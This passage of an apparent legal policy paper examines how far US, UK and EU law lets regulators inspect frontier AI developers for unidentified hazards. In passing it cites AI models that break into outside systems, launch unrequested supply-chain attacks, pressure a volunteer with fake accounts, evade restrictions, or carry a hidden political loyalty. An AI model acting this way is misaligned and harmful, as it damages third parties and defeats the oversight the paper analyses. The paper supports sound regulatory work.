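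The doctrine probably does not cover a power to inspect. The rulings that the three Justices discussed concerned commands or very large transfers of money: cancelling $430 billion of student debt, requiring vaccination for 84 million people, and shifting the country away from coal. None involved a demand for information. The emergency statute in the tariff case also lists "investigate" separately from "regulate", and six Justices agreed that each verb in the list authorises a distinct kind of action. An investigation can take up a developer's time and expose its secrets, but the developer can usually keep training and selling models in the meantime.

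A court might still apply the major questions doctrine if, for example, a developer cannot release a model until an inspection ends, because the power to inspect then works as a power to forbid. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a requirement of government approval for AI models would raise a major question. They add that Congress would not have to spell out every measure, so long as the statute made clear that the agency could take measures of that kind.

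The other situation is when officials find a broad new use for an old statute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required developers to report their training of powerful models and the results of tests in which people tried to make them misbehave. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, trace this requirement to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. The section allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when needed to administer the Act. Officials had mostly used it to survey industries that supply the military, and their last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument weak, and it does seem to apply better to a ban than to a reporting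 requirement. But nobody brought the dispute to court before the order was revoked, so the order shows only that a government once used an old information power in this way.

An AI regulator should not expect a court to read a vague statute broadly on the ground that a danger is new. Officials might argue that Congress could not have listed dangers it did not foresee, but the Supreme Court rejected the government's similar argument about emergencies in the student-debt case. The three Justices who used the doctrine in the tariff case rejected it again, warning that officials with emergency powers are tempted to find emergencies. Congress would have to state in the statute that its purpose is to find new dangers.

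### What an agency may demand to see

The most common inspection power in American law is the administrative subpoena, an agency's demand for documents or testimony. If a company refuses, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the judge checks the demand against the statute. Cases on these subpoenas are more directly relevant to an inspector's daily work than the cases on delegation.

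Early courts were suspicious of open-ended searches. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the FTC was investigating the tobacco trade and claimed a right to go through two companies' business correspondence. Justice Holmes refused to believe that Congress had meant to authorise "fishing expeditions" into private papers. The FTC's statute gave it access to "documentary evidence", which Holmes took to mean documents that were evidence of something, not every document a company owned. He based the ruling on Congress's intent, although the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches strongly influenced his reading. Congress could therefore change part of the result by writing a different statute.

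Later courts allowed agencies much broader investigations. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), officials wanted a newspaper company's records to find out whether the federal wage law covered the company and whether it had broken that law. The company argued that the officials first had to show that the law applied. The Supreme Court held that they needed neither a pending charge nor proof of coverage, as long as Congress had authorised the investigation for a lawful purpose and the documents were relevant to it. The ruling would help a regulator that does not yet know whether a developer's model is above the statutory threshold, if Congress has authorised it to investigate that question.

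*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) supplied the test that courts still use. The FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order against them. Justice Jackson wrote that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. He added that even if the FTC had acted only out of "official curiosity", law-enforcing agencies may investigate to satisfy themselves that corporate behaviour is consistent with the law and the public interest.

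That passage is the best support in the older cases for advance inspection, but it has limits. The salt producers were already under an order, so the FTC had a definite rule to check against. The words "public interest" cover more than compliance, yet the Court did not hold that an agency may look for dangers that no statute directs it to consider. Jackson also warned that an investigation can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter under inquiry, that it exceeds the agency's power. A regulator looking for unidentified hazards therefore needs a statute that makes that search part of the matter under inquiry.

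*EEOC v. Shell Oil Co.* (1984) shows how a statute can limit what counts as relevant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may demand only evidence relevant to a charge of discrimination that somebody has filed. The Supreme Court contrasted this with agencies that may demand any records relevant to matters within their jurisdiction. It read "relevant" generously enough to give the Commission access to almost anything that might cast light on the allegations, but not so generously that the charge requirement had no effect. If an AI statute allowed inspection only after a reported incident, courts would probably measure relevance against that incident, and inspectors could not demand evidence about a hazard unconnected to it.

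Congress need not list the techniques an inspector may use. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused the EPA a second inspection of a chemical plant, so the agency hired a photographer to photograph it from the air. The Clean Air Act did not mention aerial photography, but the Supreme Court held that authority to investigate generally includes the usual and useful methods of investigating. By the same reasoning, a regulator with power to test models could probably use an automated auditing agent that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

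*Dow Chemical* concerned methods of investigation, so a regulator could not use it to widen an investigation's purpose. The Court stressed that members of the public could have taken similar photographs. Nobody outside a developer can ordinarily copy its weights, so the case gives weaker support for an implied power to copy them. Entering a developer's premises raises separate questions about searches and warrants.

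The most awkward case for open-ended inspection is *CFPB v. Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2017), in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau demanded information from a body that accredits colleges. The Bureau's statute requires each demand to state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. The Bureau wrote only that it was looking for "unlawful acts and practices" in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce the demand because neither the recipient nor a judge could tell from such a general description what the inquiry was about. The court did not decide whether a better-drafted demand would have been lawful.

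Congress imposed that requirement on the Bureau by statute, and an AI statute need not include it. If it did, a regulator looking for an unidentified hazard could hardly comply, because it would have no suspected violation to describe. Even without the requirement, a judge needs some account of the inquiry to decide whether the documents are relevant to it.

### One demand under two statutes

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not released it, and a regulator demands all of its internal test records under a statute that clearly covers unreleased models. Some of the records concern pathogens and hacking, and many concern coding, translation and tone. In one, an engineer noted that the model kept steering conversations in favour of a particular politician, much like the planted loyalty that Lamerton and Roger's auditors struggled to find. The regulator does not know that this record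 exists.

Under one possible statute, the regulator may demand information relevant to three named risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. The demand identifies one model and one kind of record, so it isn't too indefinite, and the dispute would be about relevance. The pathogen and hacking tests are plainly relevant. The coding tests probably are too, because skill at coding contributes to skill at hacking and logs of long coding tasks might show a model evading its restrictions. The regulator could cite UK AISI's discovery of supply-chain attacks in the records of exercises designed to measure something else.

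The translation tests are harder to justify, and the record about the politician fits none of the three risks unless the regulator can connect it to loss of control, which it cannot do for a record it has never heard of. A court would probably enforce most of the demand and either refuse the rest or ask for a better explanation. The developer's own lawyers would then sort the records, and they could in good faith leave out the one about the politician. The regulator could first ask for an index of every test, which is a lighter demand and easier to defend, but the index would help only if its entry for the test involving the politician hinted at what the engineer had seen.

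Now suppose the statute's purpose is to detect serious risks to public safety from frontier models, and it lets the regulator demand any information reasonably relevant to that purpose. Almost every record of how the model behaves could help reveal such a risk, including the record of the translation tests, since a model might behave differently in another language. The regulator could obtain that record even if the developer objected, on a fair reading of the statute, that "public safety" means physical harm and does not cover political influence. Evidence of any hidden aim is relevant to whether a model might do something physically dangerous.

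The developer's remaining argument, from *American Tobacco*, would be that the regulator is searching through everything in the hope that something will turn up. But Congress intended this statute to be used to find the unexpected, so Holmes's doubts about what Congress intended carry much less weight here. The demand is also narrower than the FTC's was, because it covers one model's test records and not the company's general correspondence. A court could still narrow it further if compliance would seriously disrupt the business, or if the regulator gave no reason for choosing this model. The regulator would find it harder to defend a demand for all of the company's emails, even under the same statute.

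Under the broader statute, inspectors could still miss the hazard among thousands of records, but under the narrower statute they might never obtain the record at all. Courts would apply the same reasoning to the definition of risk in a real bill, such as the FRONTIER Act in the United States.

### The British rules

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving officials too much discretion, because Parliament is sovereign. A developer in Britain would have to argue about what the Act means. If an official goes beyond the powers in the Act, the action is ultra vires and a court can quash it.

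The purpose of the Act also limits an official who stays within its literal words. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), dairy farmers complained about prices under a milk marketing scheme. The minister had discretion to refer complaints to a committee but refused to refer this one. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act, which judges work out by reading the Act as a whole. If Parliament created a power to detect serious risks from AI, officials could not use it to collect a developer's trade secrets for a rival or to gather evidence for an unrelated tax dispute. A broadly stated purpose would still let them investigate a danger that no minister had mentioned.

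British judges also expect clear words before they accept that Parliament has authorised a serious intrusion on basic rights. In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002) a tax inspector used a general power over documents to demand a bank's legal advice about a tax scheme. The House of Lords held that the general wording did not override the confidentiality of legal advice. In a 2021 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the High Court considered a statute that lets ministers authorise interference with property, including computer hacking. It held that the statute did not permit general warrants, which leave officials to choose which people or property to target.

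A British regulator could therefore probably obtain the unreleased model's test records under a broad power to demand information about serious risks. It would need more specific statutory wording to obtain the developer's legal advice about those tests, or to enter the developer's computer systems without consent.

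## When does the US Constitution allow inspection without suspicion?

Even an inspection that Congress has clearly authorized must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows a warrant only on probable cause. In a criminal case, probable cause means good reason to believe that evidence of a crime is in the place to be searched. An inspector looking for a hazard that nobody has identified could never meet that standard. But since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied a looser test to regulatory inspections, under which officials often need a warrant but seldom need suspicion.

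Officials don't need a warrant if the developer consents. They also don't need one to buy access to a public model and query it, since any customer may do that. The cases below matter when a developer refuses consent.

### Warrants without suspicion

*Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) began with a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building. The manager told the inspector that a tenant, Roland Camara, was living in part of the ground floor in breach of the building's permit. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court sided with Camara. It reasoned, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), that without a warrant an occupant cannot know whether the inspection is necessary, how far the inspector may go or whether the inspector has any authority.

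The Court also changed what a judge must find before issuing such a warrant. The city had to show that the building met reasonable standards for inspecting an area, such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. It did not need evidence about Camara's rooms. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse.

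Suppose Congress let a regulator inspect every developer within six months of a training run above a set threshold of computation. A judge could issue a warrant after checking that the developer had finished such a run, without evidence of a problem with the model. The standards in *Camara* govern which premises officials may enter and when, so officials would not need to identify a hazard to get the warrant.

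The lack of an identified hazard matters more when a judge has to say what the inspectors may examine. A housing inspector works from a building code, so both he and the tenant know which features of the rooms are relevant. A warrant to look for any danger at an AI company would need some other limit, such as a list naming the model, the machines that run it, and the logs and test records about it.

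In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business without a warrant or any complaint about the business, relying on a statute that allowed warrantless searches of work areas. The government argued that an owner who could insist on a warrant would fix violations while the inspector was away getting one. The Supreme Court answered that inspectors can obtain warrants without telling the owner, and that most businesses would consent anyway. Its main objection was to the discretion the statute gave officers in the field over when and whom to search. A warrant would show that a neutral official had found the inspection reasonable and part of a plan with "specific neutral criteria".

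Surprise matters more when inspecting AI than when inspecting wiring, because someone can delete a log in seconds. A regulator can preserve surprise by getting a warrant without notifying the company. The burden of getting warrants is also a weaker reason to skip them than it was in *Barlow's*. The workplace statute in that case reached practically every business in interstate commerce, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* notes, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. With so few companies, officials might single out one they dislike, but a regulator can largely avoid this by inspecting all of them on the same schedule.

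*Camara* allows entry without a warrant in an emergency, and *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978) shows when that exception ends. Firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and seize evidence in plain view. Investigators who come back later to find the cause need an administrative warrant. If they find probable cause of arson and want more evidence for a prosecution, they need a criminal warrant. If a model were attacking outside systems during a training run, officials could probably enter without a warrant to stop it, but they would need one to return the next week and find out why it happened.

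### The exception for closely regulated industries

The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in some trades, beginning with alcohol. *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) arose after federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. The Court held that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, since such laws were older than the Fourth Amendment. It still ruled against the agents, because the statute punished a refusal with a fine and did not allow them to break in.

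In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court upheld the warrantless inspection of a pawnshop's gun storeroom, even though gun dealing had no comparable history of regulation. The Court reasoned that tracing weapons was important and that inspections had to be unannounced to work. The dealer had also chosen to enter a heavily regulated trade, and he received a copy of the laws defining the inspector's authority every year. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) also allowed warrantless inspections of mines, including stone quarries, where federal law set a minimum number of inspections a year.

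*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard that dismantled cars, turned these rulings into a three-part test for warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries. Such an inspection is reasonable if the government has a substantial interest behind the regulation, warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulation, and the inspection programme is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. To meet the third condition, the programme must give owners notice that the law authorises the search, properly define the search's scope and limit the inspectors' discretion.

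An AI statute would probably meet the condition about the government's interest. The Tenth Circuit reads it as requiring some factual support for the claim that regulating this particular industry would help. The 2026 incidents, in which models under test broke into the systems of real organisations, provide such support.

Necessity is harder to show. The Tenth Circuit wants evidence from practice that the government could not enforce its rules with warrants. It cites a case in which the government lost partly because only one precious-metals dealer in three years had refused an inspector. American developers now accept government testing voluntarily, and if they keep doing so, their cooperation will count against a regulator that claims it cannot wait for a warrant. The regulator's best reply is that logs are easy to delete, but a duty to keep them for a set period would solve much of that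 problem without warrantless entry.

An unidentified hazard causes the most trouble under the last condition. In *Dewey*, the statute and its regulations set out every standard that a mine had to meet, so operators knew what inspectors were checking. In *Burger*, the police could look only at the vehicles, parts and records covered by the junkyard's record-keeping duties, and only during business hours. In both cases, the Court referred to owners who know they face periodic inspections "undertaken for specific purposes". If a statute let officials look for any serious risk, a judge might not consider that purpose specific.

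Congress could still specify the model, the records, the hours and the frequency of visits. No court has decided whether such limits can make up for giving inspectors broad freedom in what they look for. The government has a reasonable argument that they can, because the wording of *Burger* requires defined scope and limited discretion, and limits on records and timing provide both. *Dewey* favours the developer, who could argue that a quarry operator knew which rules to comply with, while an AI company facing an open-ended search does not.

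Inspectors who come across evidence of a crime may usually pass it on. Justia notes that the Court in *Burger* accepted this as a consequence of a genuine regulatory scheme. But officials who used AI inspections mainly to gather evidence for prosecutions would lose the looser rules, because the scheme must have a regulatory purpose.

### Precompliance review

The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. Violations carried up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck the rule down because it gave hotel owners no chance for "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the owner faces a penalty for refusing it.

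The requirement is modest because review must occur only if an owner objects, and the Court has never prescribed its exact form. Officers who fear that the owner will falsify a register can guard it until the hearing.

A business must generally have a chance to contest an inspection demand before a neutral decision-maker before it can be penalized for refusing. This may be the most important rule for an AI regulator, because inspectors can get much of what they need, such as records, data and access to a model, without entering a building. A court would probably strike down a fine that applied as soon as a developer refused to hand over its weights. The same demand would be much safer if the developer had ten days to object before a judge. An administrative subpoena that only a court can enforce already meets the requirement. The regulator would also want power to order the developer to preserve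 its logs while an objection is pending.

The statute may not have to create its own procedure for challenging a demand. An advocacy brief by the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a non-profit law firm that litigates against government overreach, describes two recent appeals. In 2025 the Second Circuit upheld New York's demands for rental information because landlords could challenge them under the state's ordinary court rules. The same year, the Fifth Circuit found that Texas businesses had enough protection against the state attorney general's demands for records, after the Texas Supreme Court made clear that recipients could seek a protective order before complying.

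Los Angeles had also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries (alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards), and that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A developer of models that can break into computer networks would find it harder to argue that its business poses no such risk. But danger is only part of the test, and frontier AI development has almost no history of inspection.

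### Can an inspection statute create its own exception?

*Dewey* contains the best argument that a new industry can be inspected without a warrant. The quarry operator pointed out that federal regulation of quarries dated only from 1966. The Court answered that a test based only on history would lead to absurd results, because a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to warrantless inspection. In *Burger* the inspection provision had been in force for just three years. The Tenth Circuit concludes from these cases that a new industry presenting a substantial new threat could count as closely regulated without any history of regulation.

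The argument against letting an inspection law itself make an industry closely regulated is that any inspection clause would then be enough to justify the inspections it authorizes. The Tenth Circuit makes this point and quotes another appeals court's doubt that government can reduce an industry's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections". In *Patel*, the city did not claim that its ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated, and the Supreme Court called that wise. The provision in *Burger* was three years old, but New York had inspected junk shops without warrants for at least 140 years, and the Court counted 38 similar state laws on car junkyards.

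The two positions are compatible if a court looks at the rest of the law without the inspection clause. The Tenth Circuit does this, weighing the history of warrantless inspection in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and how dangerous the industry would be if left unregulated. Licences, safety standards and record-keeping duties written for frontier developers would help the government's case. A statute that only let officials inspect would give the government very little to rely on besides danger, though it might look gentler on the industry.

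On these factors, American frontier developers are probably not closely regulated in 2026. Congress has passed no comprehensive regulatory scheme, and California's law mostly requires companies to publish and report information. The danger factor favours the government, but courts disagree about its weight. According to the Tenth Circuit, three appeals courts treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to treat it as essential.

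An AI regulator would also have to prove the danger with known hazards, such as computer intrusion, and then use the exception to search for unknown ones. The Supreme Court has not ruled that out, but a cautious judge could limit warrantless inspections to the dangers that justified them.

### How courts are applying the exception

*Johnson v. Smith* concerned a man who trains other people's bird dogs at his home in Kansas. State law let officials inspect his kennel without a warrant or notice. A trial court dismissed his challenge, but in June 2024 the Tenth Circuit sent the case back for evidence. Kansas must now prove that kennels like his are closely regulated and that inspecting them without a warrant is reasonable.

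The court defined the industry narrowly as boarding and training kennels, whose customers already have reason to watch over their dogs. Kansas had wanted to include breeders and pet shops, where neglect is a familiar problem. The court found that 34 states regulated pet businesses, but only nine allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of kennels like Johnson's other than for a first licence or a complaint. In an AI case, a narrow definition would help the government show danger, because its evidence is much stronger for the training of frontier models than for software as a whole, almost none of which is dangerous. However, frontier model training has an even shorter history as an industry.

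Kansas law also treated taking a licence as consent to inspection. The Tenth Circuit revived Johnson's claim that the state could not make him give up his Fourth Amendment rights in exchange for a licence. Congress therefore could not avoid these rules simply by making consent to any search a condition of a licence to train models.

Other disputes concern the continuous supply of data. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry GPS trackers. ELR's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of a challenge to this rule. A fisherman, Frank Thompson, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In the brief mentioned above, the Liberty Justice Center supported him, arguing that even closely regulated businesses keep a right to precompliance review and that the First Circuit had disregarded this right. The Supreme Court's docket,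 *No. 25-1105* (2026), shows that the Center withdrew its brief in May. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman* reports that the Court refused on 5 October 2026 to hear Thompson's appeal.

The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case does not mean that it agrees with the First Circuit. That ruling remains in force in the First Circuit, while the Fifth Circuit decided in 2023 that charter fishing boats, which also had to transmit their location, did not belong to a closely regulated industry. A developer's prospects could therefore depend on where it sues. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, which has applied the exception to day-care centres in private homes and to massage parlours. Those decisions suggest that the court is more open to the government's side than *Patel* alone would indicate.

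The closest case to AI oversight may be a challenge by Wheely, a luxury car service, to New York City's trip-reporting rules. Each month, car services must report every trip to the city, with times and with pick-up and drop-off points accurate to about three feet. A federal judge ruled for the city on 10 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), which is the losing side's account, lists three grounds for the ruling: car services are closely regulated, the rules are a reasonable inspection scheme, and in any case a company can get precompliance review by suing in state court. The appeal was before the Second Circuit in August, when Giannotti (2026) covered it in *Privacy ‘an asymmetrical risk’ for the rich*.

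A regulator might impose a similar duty on AI developers, such as submitting every safety-test result or a weekly summary of monitoring alerts. Such reports would suit a search for unidentified hazards, since officials could look for patterns that the company had missed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), an advocacy brief supporting Wheely, raises an objection that would apply equally to these reports. The Chamber argues that precompliance review lets a company contest the scope of a particular demand, but a rule that requires all the records all the time leaves nothing particular to contest. The Chamber adds that if the mere existence of a state lawsuit cured the problem, the lawsuit would defeat itself.

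The objection is serious, but a judge could still ask whether the rule as a whole requires more than its purpose justifies. An AI developer would also have a weaker privacy argument than Wheely if the reports covered tests rather than customers' conversations. If the Second Circuit rules for the city only because companies can sue, legislators could require continuous reporting without showing that AI is closely regulated.

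### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A developer may also object that inspection takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA research data in order to sell pesticides. For a period, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so the government would owe compensation if it disclosed such data submitted during that period or used them to assess a rival's product. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because it knew the new conditions and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

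Model weights and training methods are valuable mainly because competitors don't have them. Officials can examine them in confidence without reducing that value, so the takings objection is mostly about what the government does afterwards, since publishing them could destroy it. The usual remedy for a taking is also payment, so the objection would rarely stop an inspection.

The developer might add that requiring it to admit inspectors is itself a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking where California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court protected health and safety inspections, saying that government may generally require access for them as a condition of a permit, licence or registration. It also said that a search consistent with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property right,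 since owners never had a right to keep out an official making a reasonable search. *Cedar Point* therefore poses little risk to a regulator that follows the warrant rules, even without a licensing scheme.

The First Amendment's protection against compelled speech is a greater threat to laws that require companies to give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reviewed an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court left the order in place while the case continued, because the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject. It did so even though the reports went to the state in confidence. A law requiring developers to describe every unforeseen danger their models might pose would invite the same objection.

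Demands for existing facts are safer, but they still carry some legal risk. The judge in Wheely's case held that reporting trip data was not compelled speech. But in August 2026 the Second Circuit, which will decide Wheely's appeal, struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to give restaurants customers' names and contact details. The Daily Record's *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the court thought the city had much less burdensome alternatives, such as asking customers to opt in. That law sent information to private businesses for commercial reasons, so a court could easily distinguish it from a confidential report to a safety regulator. Inspection has an advantage over self-assessment here because officials can collect the test logs and write the opinion on risk themselves.

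### What an American regulator could safely do

The legally safest plan would be for the regulator to visit every frontier developer on a published schedule and get a warrant if a company refuses entry. Between visits, it could subpoena existing test records and logs, but it could not penalize a company for withholding them until a judge had heard any objection. Officials would not need to suspect anything or name the hazard, but each warrant or subpoena should name the model and the kinds of records or systems involved. The regulator could follow the same procedure to test an unreleased model, though no court has yet decided how the Fourth Amendment applies to copying weights or running a model against the company's wishes.

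Automatic reporting of logs and alerts is constitutionally doubtful until the Second Circuit decides Wheely's case, and may remain so in other circuits afterwards. Unannounced visits without a warrant are also doubtful. They would have a fair chance of being upheld only if a statute also imposed detailed safety duties on frontier developers and the regulator could show that warrants had failed or would fail. The same applies to stationing officials permanently inside a company without its consent, because their presence would lack the fixed times and limited scope that led the Supreme Court to uphold the inspections in *Burger*.

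A law that let any official demand any information at any time, with immediate fines for refusal, would probably be unconstitutional under the reasoning in *Patel*, however serious the danger. Warrantless searches would probably be unconstitutional too if officials could search any developer they chose.

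## What may the European Commission examine under the AI Act, and how do courts limit it?

Congress has not passed an inspection law for frontier AI, so the American limits apply to a statute not yet written. The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act. The AI Office, which examines models under the Act, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its decisions count as the Commission's, and a developer can challenge them in the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

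The Act doesn't mention hazards that nobody has identified. Whether officials may look for them depends on the conditions for using each power and on the definition of systemic risk. It also depends on court rulings about Commission officials who search companies for evidence of cartels.

### Alerts and requests for information

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, whose tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure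 to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, at least a simple majority of members, or 31 of the 60, must back an alert.

An alert about risk is of little use for an unidentified hazard, because 31 experts would have to agree on a danger they can describe and support with facts. An alert is better suited to a hazard that researchers have found in one model and suspect in another, such as the unrequested supply-chain attacks that UK AISI measured.

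*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission can do so without receiving an alert or suspecting a breach, but it must be checking compliance with a duty under the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

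For models with systemic risk, that condition is easy to meet. Article 55 obliges their developers to test them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks (including those that stem from development) and report serious incidents. If the AI Office demands every record of unexpected behaviour in a model's tests, it can explain that it is checking whether the developer assessed the risks properly. That request would cover the engineer's note about a model that favoured one politician. The AI Office would find it much harder to show that it needs all the safety team's emails.

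The scientific panel may also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks, which include warning about systemic risks. The information doesn't have to be for checking compliance, but the panel must substantiate its request, and the access must be necessary and proportionate.

### Two grounds for evaluating a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model directly after consulting the Board, which is made up of member state representatives. To assess compliance, the Office may do this only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. To investigate systemic risks, it doesn't have to request documents first, but it may examine only models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk.

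Article 92 allows officials to investigate systemic risks "in particular following a qualified alert". The AI Office can probably begin such an investigation on its own initiative, without any harm, reported incident or suspected breach, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats an alert as the trigger. The words "in particular" normally introduce the main example of something and not the only one, and the drafters wrote an explicit condition for compliance evaluations. On this reading, Article 92 is a power of advance inspection, but the European Commission must still give a purpose and reasons when it requests access.

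Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require mitigation where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. This does not depend on a breach, so a developer that had followed every rule might still have to fix a danger that nobody had thought of. The Commission may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act requires only that these harsher measures be "necessary and appropriate" and sets no threshold of evidence for them, though a court would surely expect more evidence for a recall than for a new safeguard.

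Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, ignores a request for information, answers one misleadingly or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum for each is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusals, although Christoph gives one of 1%. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before it imposes a fine, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

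### Whether "reasonably foreseeable" excludes the unforeseen

The definition the European Commission has to apply covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affect the Union market. This effect must come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and products that build on the model.

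The definition can be read to cover a search for hazards that nobody has identified, although a developer could argue that nobody can reasonably foresee the effects of such hazards. "Reasonably foreseeable" describes effects, not their causes. It was foreseeable that an AI agent might damage other people's computer systems, and the definition does not also require it to have been foreseeable that the agent would create fake accounts to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. "Reasonably" also suggests an objective standard, so the test would be what a careful developer could have foreseen, even if no developer did. The word "actual" covers effects already happening, however surprising.

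Article 92 allows an evaluation "to investigate" systemic risks. Officials would have nothing left to investigate if they first had to prove that a risk met every part of the definition, so a court is more likely to require only a plausible link between the examination and one of the listed interests. On this reading, the definition excludes only harms that have not yet happened and that no careful person would expect. The listed interests include society as a whole, so few harms would be excluded.

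The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities may exclude more hazards. A badly secured test network would probably not qualify, because it is dangerous with weaker models too. Nor would an odd string of characters that makes many language models malfunction, both strong and weak. Unrequested supply-chain attacks fit the definition better, because in UK AISI's tests GPT-5.5 never made one and the more advanced GPT-6 Astra often did. But officials often cannot tell whether a hazard is specific to advanced models until after the examination, so this requirement would limit what the Commission does with a finding more than its power to examine.

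The Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses unforeseen risks more directly. The Commission published it in July 2025 as one way for developers to comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks, considering the model's characteristics and what they know about similar models. Their model evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that did not sign.

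The Code helps the Commission in a dispute about purpose, because it would be strange if developers had to look for risks beyond the four on the list but officials checking their work could not. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's definition. A developer that refused to sign could comply in another way and insist that the court consider only the Act.

### What access to a model includes

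The Commission's implementing regulation on these proceedings has been in force since 10 August 2026. The Commission may require API access, source code, weights, the same access as the developer's staff, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set minimum speeds and capacity. These rules could exempt EU officials from the query limits that restrict most outside evaluators.

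Each decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and the time limit. An official who wants access similar to an employee's therefore has to know roughly what the company's employees can access. The "structured dialogue" that Article 92 provides for beforehand seems the natural place to find out, since the AI Office can use it to ask about internal testing and safeguards.

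It is doubtful whether access to a model includes logs of its past activity. The regulation refers to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, and a log is more naturally a record about the model than an element of it. The Commission could argue that employees who can use a model can usually read its logs. If that argument failed, it would have to request the logs under Article 91 and tie the request to compliance. This is an important weakness when looking for unidentified hazards, because old logs revealed the three break-ins that Anthropic had missed.

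The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what officials do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer might read the tests and train its next model to pass them. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft referred to disabling and removing logging measures, whereas the final text refers only to disabling them. If the developer later claims that officials went beyond their stated purpose, it may have no record of its own to support the claim. The judge would then depend on the Commission's records, so the Commission ought to keep complete ones.

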